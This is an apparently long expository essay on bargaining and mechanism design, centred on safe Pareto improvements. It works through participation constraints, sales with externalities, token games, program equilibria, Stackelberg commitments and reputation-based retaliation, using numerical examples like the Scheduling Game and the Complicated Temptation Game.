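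His payoff from refusing a deal therefore depends on what she does next. Suppose she offers him a contract, worth 1 to him, that fixes the meeting in slot 1 and needs both signatures. If the assistants will otherwise negotiate as usual, he expects 1.6 from refusing, so he refuses. But if she can bind her assistant to slot 1 when he doesn't sign, refusing gets him at most 1, so he may as well sign. The contract then satisfies the participation constraint, because he does no worse by signing than by refusing. Yet it still leaves him worse off by 2 if the assistants would have met in slot 2.

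This problem doesn't arise in Myerson's auctions because the outside option is fixed at zero. A selfish designer who could lower it would usually want to. Suppose the town charges people 2 for leaving the seller's shop without buying anything. The low-value buyer will now pay up to 8 for a good he values at 6, and the high-value buyer will pay up to 12. The seller earns 8 by charging 8, or 6 by charging 12, so she charges 8. The exit fee raises her profit by 2, although she never collects it. The low-value buyer ends up 2 worse off than if he had never gone in, but the participation constraint still holds because he would also lose 2 by leaving.

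### Buyers who pay to prevent a sale

A seller may have this power even if she can't charge people for leaving. In Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, each buyer cares about who gets the object if he doesn't. For instance, a firm loses profits when a competitor acquires a patent. The seller can't take money from a buyer who stays out or force the object on him, but she can sell it to somebody who will use it to hurt him, and staying out doesn't protect him from that.

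A small example shows how their scheme works. Suppose two hostile countries, A and B, might buy some weapons. The weapons are worth 2 to either country, and each would suffer a loss of 5 if the other got them. If nobody buys, both get 0. The seller announces the following terms. If only one country joins the sale, it gets the weapons for 1.9. If both join, she sells to neither, and each pays her 4.9. If neither joins, she keeps the weapons and nobody pays. These are the payoffs, with A's first:

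| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | −4.9, −4.9 | 0.1, −5 |
| **A stays out** | −5, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The seller has put the countries in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where joining is slightly better for each whatever the other does. Both join, so she collects 9.8 and keeps the weapons. Each country takes part voluntarily because its outside option is −5 when the other joins, but it still ends up 4.9 below the status quo.

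The seller threatens each buyer with a sale to the rival that would hurt him most if he refuses to join. If every sale would harm the other buyers by more than the object is worth to its new owner, she keeps the object and charges all the buyers for not selling it. Jehiel and colleagues prove that, if everyone knows all the values, no other scheme earns her more, apart from the small amount she gives up to make joining strictly better than refusing.

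Private information reduces the seller's power but doesn't remove it. In their example with two buyers, each buyer's value for the object and the harm he would do to the other by owning it are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer who refuses to take part expects to lose 1/2, because the seller will give the object to his rival. Under her best scheme, she sells only if the higher value is above 3/4, and each buyer pays at least 3/8 even if he has no chance of winning. A buyer with a value below 3/4 pays the 3/8 and expects to lose another 1/8 from a possible sale to his rival, for the same total of 1/2. We can work out from their formulas that a buyer with the highest possible value, 1, expects to lose 9/32. So every buyer takes part even though he expects to do worse than if there were no sale.

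The buyers would be better off if they all refused. But Jehiel and colleagues find that, without private information, such a boycott is unstable, because a buyer who breaks it gets the object for slightly less than it is worth to him. If buyers can pay each other to stay out, they can find an agreement that beats the seller's scheme unless one of them values the object very highly. A seller who anticipates a particular agreement can still design her scheme to break it.

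Jehiel and colleagues had Ukraine in mind. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with 176 intercontinental missiles. Russia and the United States didn't want the missiles, but they worried about who else might get them. In 1994, as Ukraine was disarming, the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons. The payments fit the model, but they also have simpler explanations, such as the expense of dismantling missiles. Jehiel and colleagues claim only that their result "adds an economic element" to Ukraine's strategy.

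In their model, the countries also have to believe the seller's threats. If country B refuses to join, her terms oblige her to sell the weapons to A for 1.9. But B would pay up to 5 to stop that sale, so the seller would be tempted to reopen the talks. A country that expected this would have less to fear from refusing. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit to her terms, and they acknowledge that she might later prefer not to carry out her threats.

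### A veto and a return to the default

Each country can refuse to take part in the sale, but neither can stop it. Suppose instead that the seller needed both countries' consent before she could sell anything or charge anybody. A country that refused would then get 0. Selling to A would be worth 2 to A and −5 to B, so no set of payments could satisfy both countries and leave the seller with a profit. She would earn nothing instead of 9.8, so her entire profit depends on neither country having a veto.

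A veto alone would not protect Player 2, however, because he also needs the default to apply when he refuses. He could block the contract for slot 1 by refusing to sign, but this did not help him when Player 1 could bind her assistant to slot 1 anyway.

If both conditions hold, a selfish Player 1 has a reason to respect the non-worsening constraint. Suppose Player 2 signs only contracts that never leave him worse off than the default. If she proposes anything else, he refuses and she gets the default outcome, which is worth 1.6 to her on the same beliefs as before. She could get that by proposing nothing, so she loses nothing by proposing only contracts he will sign. She can no longer get 3 by binding herself to slot 1, and her best proposal is the SPI worth 2.2.

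Oesterheld and Conitzer mention one arrangement that could meet both conditions, a contract that takes effect only once all the players have signed it. If the representatives otherwise play as they would have anyway, a player who refuses to sign gets the default. But under the conditional program that makes the SPI an equilibrium in the Demand Game, a player who refuses faces an army instead of the default. The same threat would work just as well to keep Aliceland in an arrangement where Alice always yields the desert and gets 0, her minimax payoff.

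The return to the default is probably the harder condition to meet. After Player 2 refuses, Player 1 still has just as much reason to bind her assistant to slot 1. She will leave the assistants to negotiate only if she can't bind hers alone, perhaps because the courts enforce only instructions that both players have signed, or if something deters her, such as the prospect of retaliation.

Even with both conditions in place, Player 2 must decide whether to veto before anyone knows how the assistants would have played. If he can assign probabilities to how they would have played and judges by his average payoff, he has no objection to the 70–30 lottery, and Player 1 can get almost 2.4 by making it slightly more generous to him. The veto then gives him only the ex ante version of the constraint. He gets the ex post version if he can still withdraw after learning what the default would have been,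 or if he refuses to sign anything that might leave him worse off.

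## Why must the improvement hold in every outcome, and not just on average?

Suppose any change to how the meeting is arranged needs both players' signatures, and if either refuses, the assistants play as they would have anyway. A player who maximises expected utility will sign whatever raises his average payoff. An SPI gives him the stronger guarantee that he won't be worse off in any outcome. This guarantee matters mainly when the players have different beliefs about how the assistants would play by default, or don't know each other's beliefs.

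### A coin toss for players who agree

Under the belief used so far (0.4 for slot 1, 0.4 for slot 2 and 0.2 for a mismatch), each player expects 1.6 from the default. Suppose that instead of negotiating, they toss a fair coin to choose between slot 1 and slot 2. Each then expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, so both sign.

The coin toss is not an SPI. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the assistants would have met in slot 2 but the coin sends them to slot 1, and Player 2 loses 2. Player 1 runs the same risk of being moved from slot 1 to slot 2. Both players accept the risk because they expect to gain more than they lose.

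*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes a contract the players could use instead of having a neutral person toss the coin. Each player seals a 1 or a 2 in an envelope. If the numbers match, the players meet in slot 1, and otherwise in slot 2. A player who picks her number at random makes both slots equally likely, whatever the other player writes.

An SPI can also give each player an expected payoff of 2 if they toss the coin only when the assistants fail to agree (1.6 + 0.2 × 2 = 2). But the assistants then have to negotiate first, so the plain coin toss is a simpler way to get the same expected payoff.

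### When each player expects to win

Suppose each player thinks the assistants will settle on that player's favourite slot with probability 0.8 and fail to agree with probability 0.2. The players in DiGiovanni and colleagues' example could hold beliefs like these, since each thinks the other will probably give way. Each expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from the default, so their expectations add up to 4.8.

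No lottery can satisfy them both. The two payoffs add up to at most 4 in every outcome, so they can't add up to more than 4 on average. A fair coin still gives each player 2, but each now sees that as a loss of 0.4.

If slot 3 replaces every mismatch, each player expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, so both sign. They can't both be right about the default, but they don't have to settle who is wrong. Player 1 thinks the change will usually leave her with slot 1 and sometimes save her from missing the meeting, and Player 2 thinks the same about slot 2.

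More generally, suppose each player assigns probability p to getting their own slot and 1 − p to a mismatch. The default is then worth 3p to each player, so both refuse the fair coin if p is greater than 2/3. Replacing mismatches with slot 3 adds 1 − p to each player's expected payoff, which is an improvement unless they are certain of getting their own slot.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's players in Chicken each expect to get 5, but they cannot both be right, since no outcome gives them more than 8 between them. The game on slips of paper avoids this problem because a player who was confident of winning at Chicken should be just as confident of winning on paper, where winning is worth at least as much.

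This is called a *token game*, meaning that what the players write matters only because they have committed to act on it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives another example, in which melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each country can claim the whole seaway or only the part that nobody owned before, and it can send its navy or just announce its claim.

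By default, both countries claim only the disputed part of the seaway, because claiming all of it is a dominated action. If one country sends its navy while the other makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If each expects to be the one that gets 5, they can't agree on a fixed plan, because it would have to give them 10 in total, and the payoffs in this game never add up to more than 7.

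In the token game, each country writes down "navy" or "announcement". They then carry out a lottery over the outcomes of the real game, including some in which both claim the whole seaway. For example, if only the first country has written "navy", the lottery gives the first country 8 and the second −1 with probability 2/3, and the reverse with probability 1/3, so their average payoffs are 5 and 2.

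| What the countries write | Default payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |
| Only the first writes "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second writes "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the first row, but their rule gives −4, which the countries can achieve on average by tossing a coin between an outcome worth −10 to each and one worth 2 to each.) A country that is certain of getting 5 loses nothing by agreeing to the token game, and one that thinks it might get less expects to gain.

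Token games also require less trust than the instructions in the Demand Game. There, each parliament had to show credibly that its representative would treat a harmless quarrel as a war, which is hard to verify without seeing how the representative makes decisions. In the token game, an observer can check afterwards whether the countries did what their slips required.

### Beliefs that nobody has to reveal

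A player may also pretend to be confident. Suppose Player 2 really expects 1.6 from the default but says he expects 2.4. If Player 1 believes him and wants to offer a lottery, she must give slot 2 a probability of at least 0.7, which leaves her at most 1.6. Exaggerating gets him 0.8 more than a lottery that just matches his true expectation. This is why Sauerberg and Oesterheld doubt that players will report their beliefs honestly.

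With an SPI, Player 1 doesn't have to consider which outcome he expects. He may still bargain over which SPI the players adopt, but he can't credibly reject one on the grounds that he was going to win anyway, because he would still win under the SPI.

Someone outside the game may be happy with an average gain. In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld use such a person to improve on ordinary Chicken, the version without the option of conceding. The payoffs in that game total 6 in every outcome except a crash, where they total −18. The players write "dare" or "swerve" on their slips as before, but whatever they write, they play an outcome worth 6 in total. They then pay each other so that each ends up with the payoff the slips call for.

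If both players have written "dare", each must end up with −9, which leaves 24 over. The players can't keep this money, because a clash would then be less bad for them and they might dare more often. So they sell the right to it beforehand. A buyer who thinks that each player will write "dare" with probability 1/6 expects to receive 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. If he pays 2/3 and the players split it equally, each gains 1/3 in every outcome.

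For the players this is an SPI, but the buyer is making an ordinary bet that he will probably lose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld see no problem with this, since the buyer has no stake in the game and no control over how the players play it. Their argument also requires that the sale not affect play. They suggest hiding the price from the players until the game is over, so that they can't learn anything about each other from it.

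### An offer he accepts whatever he believes

We can now derive the non-worsening constraint from Player 1's ignorance of what Player 2 believes. Write g(d) for his gain from her proposal when the default outcome would have been d, and β(d) for the probability he gives to d. He signs if

Σ β(d) g(d) ≥ 0.

If g(d) is never negative, this sum can't be negative either, so he signs regardless of his beliefs (assuming he signs when indifferent). If g(d) is negative for some outcome, he refuses if he is certain of that outcome. He would therefore accept a proposal under every possible belief if and only if it satisfies the non-worsening constraint.

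A selfish expected-utility maximiser has a reason to care about the other player's payoff in each outcome separately, because she wants his signature and doesn't know which outcomes he considers likely. The resulting constraint has the same form as an ex post participation constraint, but it comes from her uncertainty about his beliefs and doesn't depend on him withdrawing after he learns how the assistants would have played.

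The argument doesn't show that her best offer is always an SPI. If she holds the original belief (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2), the SPI that turns each mismatch into slot 1 gives her an expected payoff of 2.2. She could add a clause that, one time in eight when the assistants settle on slot 2, sends them to slot 1 instead. This would raise her expected payoff by 0.4 × 1/8 × 2 = 0.1, to 2.3.

If Player 2 gives slot 2 a probability of 0.8, he expects to lose 0.8 × 1/8 × 2 = 0.2 from the clause and gain 0.2 from the repaired mismatches, so he breaks even and signs. If he gives slot 2 a probability of 0.9 and a mismatch 0.1, he expects to lose 0.225 and gain only 0.1, so he refuses. Player 1 can therefore take a little more than an SPI allows if she knows he isn't too confident about slot 2.

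If he refuses, she gets the default, which is worth 1.6 to her, instead of the 2.2 she could have had without the clause. She gains 0.1 from the clause if he signs and loses 0.6 if he doesn't, so it is worth adding only if she thinks the chance that he refuses is below 1/7. How close her best offer comes to an SPI depends on how much she knows about his beliefs. If she can't even put probabilities on what he believes, only an SPI guarantees that he will sign.

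All of this assumes she can make only one offer. If she could still propose an SPI after he refused a greedier offer, she would have less to lose by trying the greedier one first. But if he expected a second offer, he would have a reason to refuse the first even if it suited him.

### Programs that read each other

So far, we have assumed that a refusal brings back the default. But players who can make binding commitments can also commit to what they will do after a refusal. The standard model for this is a *program game*, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses that player's action. A Nash equilibrium of a program game is called a *program equilibrium*. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), program games can also describe some human interactions, such as those that involve mutually conditional commitments.

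Commitments that depend on each other can be circular. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each commitment respond to the text of the other commitment rather than to the resulting action. "We will match any price our competitors post" always leads to a definite price, because the posted price is already in the advertisement.

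*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses this idea to get cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, both players get 3. If one player submits a different program, the other program defects and that player gets at most 2, so neither player gains by switching.

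Oesterheld and Conitzer add one instruction to the programming language that tells the representative to play a given game as well as it can. Programs like Tennenholtz's can then carry out an SPI, as the conditional program did in the Demand Game. In general, if one player submits a different text, the other programs hold that player to the minimax payoff.

These programs are in equilibrium if, as the theorem mentioned earlier requires, the default gives each player at least the minimax payoff. Write v₂ for Player 2's minimax payoff. The proof for him is short:

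v₂ ≤ E[u₂(Π(Γ))] ≤ E[u₂(Π(Γˢ))].

The first inequality is the assumption about the default, and the second holds because Γˢ is an SPI. Player 2 can get at most v₂ by submitting a different program, so he has nothing to gain from doing so. The same argument applies to Player 1.

The proof uses the non-worsening constraint only to show that the SPI gives Player 2 at least v₂ on average. It would also work for any other arrangement that does this for both players. The proof doesn't show why the improvement should hold in every outcome, since all three quantities in it are averages.

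### How low the floor can be

In the Scheduling Game, Player 1 can hold Player 2 to a very low payoff by making her choice of slot unpredictable. Suppose she chooses slot 1 with probability 3/7, slot 2 with probability 1/7 and slot 3 with probability 3/7. He knows these probabilities but not which slot she will choose. His options are then worth

- 3/7 × 1 = 3/7 if he goes to slot 1,
- 1/7 × 3 = 3/7 if he goes to slot 2,
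- 3/7 × 1 = 3/7 if he goes to slot 3.

She can't push his payoff any lower, because making one slot less likely means making another more likely, and he could go to that one. His minimax payoff is therefore 3/7, or about 0.43. Hers is the same, because he can do the corresponding thing to her.

Now suppose both players submit a program that goes to slot 1 if the other program has the same text and otherwise holds the other player to 3/7. Both programs go to slot 1, and the players get (3, 1). Player 1 can't do better than 3, and Player 2 would get at most 3/7 by submitting another program, so this is an equilibrium. But Player 2 expected 1.6 from the default and now gets 1.

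Slot 1 is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so it is stable without this threat. But the threat can also stabilize arrangements that would otherwise be unstable. Suppose the players' programs jointly toss a coin to decide between meeting in slot 3 and not meeting at all. Each player expects 0.5, far below the default, but neither can gain by submitting a different program because 0.5 is more than 3/7.

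Results of this kind are called *folk theorems*, after similar results about repeated games, where players punish each other in later rounds. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can give the players any payoffs they could get by randomising independently, as long as nobody gets less than the minimax payoff. This doesn't cover the fair coin between slots 1 and 2, because players who randomised separately between those slots would miss each other half the time and expect only 1 each. Kalai and colleagues extend the result to lotteries the players run together, which include the fair coin.

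Their commitments are voluntary in the sense that either player may decline to make one and simply play the game, but declining doesn't restore the default. If Player 2 declines, Player 1's commitment makes her switch from her default play to the strategy that holds him to 3/7.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out another limit of folk theorems. These theorems show that players could keep to any of a large range of efficient agreements, but to choose one, the players may first have to agree on what would have happened by default. An SPI lets them avoid having to agree on this.

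If the players require only that an arrangement be an equilibrium, Player 2 might have to accept as little as his minimax payoff. His default payoff becomes the minimum only if refusing the arrangement restores the default.

### If the players can't enforce punishments

Carrying out the threat to hold Player 2 to 3/7 would also hurt Player 1. She would get 3/7 × 3 = 9/7, or about 1.29, if he responded by going to slot 1, and less if he went to either of the other slots. She expects 1.6 from the default, so if he actually refused, she would rather let the assistants negotiate. This doesn't matter in the equilibrium, because he never refuses and her program would carry out the punishment even if she no longer wanted it.

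Celik and Peters (2014), in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, study contracts that can't bind players to punish someone for refusing to take part. The contracts take effect only if they agree with each other. Otherwise they are void, and everyone is free to choose how to play the default game. For example, a firm that refuses to join a cartel faces ordinary competition, but the other firms can't have bound themselves to cut their prices to zero if it refuses. Each player therefore gets at least what he would get from playing the default game after a refusal.

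A player may still get less than he would have if nobody had proposed a contract. Celik and Peters compare this to a couple who discuss marriage and fail to agree. They can make all the same choices as before, but each has learned something about the other, so they may behave differently. Similarly, a contract offer can reveal private information that changes how the players play the default game.

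The paper's example has two firms that choose how much to produce. Firm 1's cost per unit is 48 or 56, Firm 2's is 52 or 80, and each firm knows only its own cost. The price is 80 minus the total amount they produce. Suppose each firm considers the other's two possible costs equally likely. We can work out from the paper's formulas that Firm 1 expects a profit of 196 from the default if its cost is 48.

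Suppose instead that Firm 2 makes an offer that reveals its cost, and Firm 1 refuses. If Firm 2's cost is 80, Firm 2 produces nothing and Firm 1 earns 256. If Firm 2's cost is 52, Firm 1 earns only about 128, partly because Firm 2 produces about 9.3 units instead of 8 once Firm 1 knows it is a strong competitor. Before learning Firm 2's cost, Firm 1 therefore expects to earn about 192 if it refuses. This is 4 less than it would expect without any negotiation, even though nobody punishes it for refusing, so it might sign a contract that leaves it slightly worse off than the original default.

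## What if only one player can commit?

Player 2 can refuse to sign a contract or to submit a program that cooperates with Player 1's. But Player 1 may not need anything from him. If she can publish an irrevocable instruction to her assistant, he can only observe it and decide how to respond.

The non-worsening constraint is hardest to justify when only Player 1 can commit, because Player 1 no longer needs Player 2's consent. Yet some SPIs need only one player to commit, and Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a selfish player may have good reason to choose such an SPI over a greedier option.

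### An improvement that one player can make alone

Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI *unilateral* if it changes the instructions of only one representative. The other representative keeps all its actions and still pursues what its player really wants.

The example is the Complicated Temptation Game. Two players each send out a robot, and each robot works on Project 1 or Project 2. Player 1 prefers Project 1 and Player 2 prefers Project 2, but the robots are more effective if they work on the same project. The robots also share a resource, which Robot 2 manages. Robot 2 can control access to it tightly (C), which slows both robots down, or give Robot 1 fairly free access (F). Robot 1 can give in to the temptation to steal the resource (T) or refrain (R). Each robot's action combines one of its two letters with a project number.

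| Robot 1 \ Robot 2 | C1 | C2 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **T2** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **R1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **R2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 5 |

(The payoffs come from Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 draft, but the project numbers follow the later journal article, which swaps them.)

Stealing gives Player 1 more than refraining in every column, so Robot 1 steals. Robot 2 therefore controls access, since Player 2 gets at least 1 that way and 0 otherwise. By the elimination assumption, the robots play the game as if it contained only the four outcomes in the top left corner. They waste effort on theft and guarding, and they may also end up on different projects.

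Suppose Player 1 publicly forbids her robot to steal. Robot 2 then has no reason to control access, because Player 2 would get 0 with tight control and at least 2 without it. The robots move to the bottom right corner, although nobody has given Robot 2 a new instruction.

However, forbidding theft isn't enough to make the change safe. In the bottom right corner, R2 gives Player 1 a payoff of 3 whatever Robot 2 does, but neither of her actions in the top left corner has a guaranteed payoff like that. The robots might therefore choose their projects differently. For example, Player 2 might worry that the robots would now be more likely to settle on Project 1.

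So Player 1 also tells her robot to value the new outcomes as it would have valued the old ones. It assigns a value of 4 if both robots work on Project 1, 2 if both work on Project 2, and 1 if they work on different projects. Player 2's payoffs need no adjustment, because each is 1 higher than the corresponding payoff in the top left corner. The new game is then isomorphic to the old one, and the robots should choose the same projects as before.

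The next table gives the true payoffs. Its last column shows them under a cruder commitment, in which Player 1 orders her robot to play R1.

| Default outcome | Default payoffs | Unilateral SPI | Player 1 orders R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on Project 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 5, 3 |
| Robot 1 on Project 1, Robot 2 on Project 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Robot 1 on Project 2, Robot 2 on Project 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 5, 3 |
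| Both on Project 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 |

Under the SPI, both players gain at least 1 in every row. Player 2 could choose his action himself after reading Player 1's instruction, so he doesn't need a representative.

### Why not simply lead?

Oesterheld and Conitzer raise the objection that Player 1 could simply order R1. Robot 2's best response is then F1, which gives Player 2 a payoff of 3 instead of 2 or 0. Player 1 gets 5 in every row. She never does worse than under the SPI, and she does better unless the robots would both have worked on Project 1. Player 2 loses 1 compared with the default if the robots would both have worked on Project 2.

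A player who commits first and expects the other to respond optimally is called a *Stackelberg leader*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied a firm that sets its output before its competitor does. The leader predicts the other player's best response to each action she could commit to, then picks the action that gives her the highest payoff. She uses his payoffs only to predict his response, so she will make the commitment that is best for her even if it leaves him worse off than the default.

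Thomas Schelling described the power of such commitments in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who would like to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price, plus the lost $5,000, would now cost him more than the house is worth to him. The seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The one exception Schelling allows is that the seller may be enraged enough to refuse out of spite.

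The greedy commitment may also be easier to make credible than the SPI, because anyone can see afterwards whether Robot 1 played R1. The SPI depends on Robot 1 pursuing the payoffs that Player 1 prescribed, which is as hard to verify as the parliaments' instructions in the Demand Game.

Player 1 might not need these made-up payoffs if she could prove what her robot would have done by default. She would then commit the robot to playing R1 whenever it would have played T1, and R2 whenever it would have played T2. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments of this type and show that finding an SPI among them is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every game.

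In most later work on SPIs, the players commit together, as in Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026). If both players have to take part, the leader's objection doesn't arise in this form.

### Player 2 may not make the best of it

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the leader's reasoning is appropriate "in many cases". But they think Player 1 often can't assume that Player 2 will best respond. If her commitment forces an unfair payoff on him, she has to consider that he may respond with hostility, even if doing so makes him worse off.

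Player 2 might have already committed himself to retaliating. Player 1 needs fine control over her representative to set up an SPI, because she has to rule out certain actions and prescribe payoffs for the rest. Player 2 needs much less control to retaliate. Before Player 1 does anything, he could simply instruct his representative to wreck any arrangement that takes advantage of him. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a player who can't construct an SPI but can still bind his representative to punish "commitment trickery" that clearly leaves him worse off.

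The other player might also be prone to anger. Many people have a sense of fairness and a desire for revenge that work like a commitment, because they will retaliate even if they gain nothing by it. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that this may be why people who move second in Ultimatum game experiments get more than standard theory predicts.

Or he might be thinking of his reputation. A player who can't commit to anything may still want others to know that he resists coercion.

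Player 2 would be unwise, though, to fight every commitment Player 1 makes without asking him. In the Complicated Temptation Game, the SPI gives him 1 more than the default in every row, and Player 1 won't offer it if she expects him to wreck both projects in response. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore think a player benefits from a reputation for accepting SPIs. Ideally, Player 1 would know that Player 2 accepts SPIs but resists commitments that leave him worse off.

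### How likely must retaliation be?

In the Scheduling Game, we can calculate how likely retaliation must be to change Player 1's mind. Suppose she can either bind her assistant to slot 1 or announce that it will go to slot 3 whenever the assistants fail to agree. The second option is an SPI, and Player 1 can bring it about alone because Player 2's assistant would rather go to slot 3 too than miss the meeting. Under the same beliefs as before, the SPI is worth 1.8 to each player.

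Let q be the probability that Player 2 responds to the slot 1 commitment by cancelling the meeting. Player 1 then gets 3 with probability 1 − q and 0 with probability q, so she expects 3(1 − q). This is more than 1.8 only if

q < 0.4.

If she thinks there is a 20% chance that he will cancel, her expected payoff from binding herself is 2.4, and she should do it. If she thinks the chance is 50%, her expected payoff is only 1.5, and she should choose the SPI.

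The threshold depends on what else she could have. If she can get the SPI that turns each mismatch into slot 1, which is worth 2.2 to her, she should bind herself only if q is below about 0.27. If she can't get any SPI and her only alternative is the default, she should bind herself if q is below about 0.47. In general, let A be her payoff from the greedy commitment if Player 2 gives way, B her payoff if he retaliates, and S her expected payoff from the best alternative that he won't resist. She should make the greedy commitment only if

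q < (A − S) / (A − B).

The threshold also depends on how he retaliates. If the two robots by default both work on Project 1 with probability 0.4, both work on Project 2 with probability 0.4, and end up on different projects in each of the two possible ways with probability 0.1, the unilateral SPI is worth 3.7 to Player 1. If Player 2 responds to R1 by controlling access to the resource, both players get 0, and she should issue the order only if q is below 0.26. He could also respond with F2, leaving access free but working on his own favourite project. Both players then get 2, and her threshold rises to about 0.43. This milder response lowers her payoff by 3 and his by only 1, while the harsher one lowers hers by 5 and his by 3.

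Player 1 can therefore conclude from her beliefs about q that her best commitment satisfies the non-worsening constraint, but if her beliefs change, she may conclude that it violates the constraint.

Retaliation also changes the argument for players who can't assign probabilities. Simple dominance favoured Player 1 binding herself to slot 1 only because Player 2 always gave way. If he might cancel in retaliation, the commitment is no longer safe for her, because she might get 0 when the default could have given her 3 or 1. A player who wants to be sure of doing at least as well as the default must rule it out, even if she has no idea how likely retaliation is.

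How much of the constraint Player 1 has to respect depends on what provokes Player 2. He usually won't find out what would have happened by default, so he won't know whether her insisting on slot 1 hurt him or, because the assistants would have missed each other, left him better off. He can't wait for proof that he has lost something, and must decide how to respond from the commitment alone.

Player 2 might object only to commitments that lower his expected payoff. Player 1 could then bind her assistant to the public result of the 70–30 lottery between slots 1 and 2. This commitment isn't an SPI, but he wouldn't object to it, and she still expects 2.4. She has a reason to respect the full constraint only if he is likely to retaliate against any commitment that could leave him worse off.

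### Would he really cancel the meeting?

Once Player 1 has bound her assistant to slot 1, Player 2 can still get a payoff of 1 there, which he would lose by cancelling. If he cares only about his own payoff from this meeting, he should turn up.

Suppose that each player chooses a plan in advance:

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | Cancels if she binds herself | Comes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Binds herself to slot 1** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
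| **Chooses the SPI** | 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8, 1.8 |

In one Nash equilibrium, Player 1 binds herself and Player 2 comes anyway. In another, she chooses the SPI because he would otherwise cancel. Neither player can gain by changing plans in this second equilibrium, but only because Player 2 never has to carry out his threat to cancel.

The economist Reinhard Selten's concept of *subgame perfection* rules out equilibria that depend on empty threats. It requires the players' plans to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that they could reach, even those they don't expect to reach. We can apply it to this game by reasoning backwards. If Player 1 has bound herself, Player 2 does better by coming, so he comes. She foresees this and binds herself, so only the equilibrium that the Stackelberg leader had in mind survives.

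*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls an agent who would reason like this a "consequentialist". Such an agent chooses entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone else's malice put him in his present situation. He is a convenient opponent for Player 1 because he will always take the best option she leaves him.

Yet even a player who cares only about consequences can want to be less accommodating. Suppose Player 2 could adopt a policy in advance, and let d be the probability that it deters a Player 1 who would otherwise have bound herself. If it works, he gets 1.8 from the SPI. If it fails, he cancels and gets 0. Without the policy he gets 1. He should therefore adopt it if

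1.8d > 1,

that is, if d is above 5/9, or about 56%. The policy makes no difference if he meets a Player 1 who would have chosen the SPI anyway, so he can leave such people out of the calculation.

He can lower this threshold by making retaliation less certain. Suppose he commits to toss a coin and cancel only if it lands heads. Player 1 now expects 1.5 from binding herself, which is still less than 1.8. If she binds herself anyway, he expects 0.5 instead of 0. The policy now benefits him if d is above 5/13, or about 38%. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". It may deter fewer people than a threat of certain retaliation.

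But a good policy is no use to him if he will abandon it when the time comes. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe three sources of hostility, which deal with this problem in different ways.

If Player 2 can bind himself before Player 1 decides, he becomes the leader. By the time she chooses, he can no longer decide to come anyway, so she compares 0 with 1.8 and chooses the SPI. This is consistent with subgame perfection, because he commits while doing so still benefits him.

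If Player 2 is hot-tempered, the payoffs in the table are wrong, because they leave out the satisfaction of spoiling Player 1's plan. If that satisfaction is worth more than 1 to him, cancelling is his best response, and a leader who understood him would expect it.

Reputation is harder to analyse. Suppose Player 2 has a series of meetings, each with a different Player 1 who knows what happened at the earlier meetings and cares only about her own. If everyone is certain that he dislikes cancelling, he can't build a reputation for it. At the last meeting he has no later meetings to influence, so he will come whatever Player 1 does. Cancelling at the meeting before that can't change what happens at the last one, so he won't cancel then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting, so he never cancels. Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because his example was a chain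 of shops trying to scare off local competitors.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson (*Reputation and Imperfect Information*) and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*) showed that deterrence can still work if the competitors are even slightly unsure what the chain is like.

In the Scheduling Game, suppose there is a small probability p that Player 2 is vengeful and always cancels when someone tries to dictate the time. A calm Player 2 may then want to imitate a vengeful one. Cancelling lowers his payoff by 1, but he gains 0.8 each time a later Player 1 chooses the SPI instead of binding herself. So cancelling can benefit him if it would deter at least two later Player 1s from binding themselves.

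With one or two meetings left, he can't scare off that many, so only a vengeful player would cancel. Player 1 is then deterred only if p is above 0.4. With three meetings left, a much lower p can be enough. Suppose p is 0.2 and a calm Player 2 would cancel with probability 3/8. The total probability that he cancels is

0.2 + 0.8 × 3/8 = 0.5,

which is enough to deter her. If she binds herself anyway and he does cancel, the next Player 1 will think that he is vengeful with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. She is then just undecided about whether to risk it, so a calm Player 2 may find that cancelling was worth the cost.

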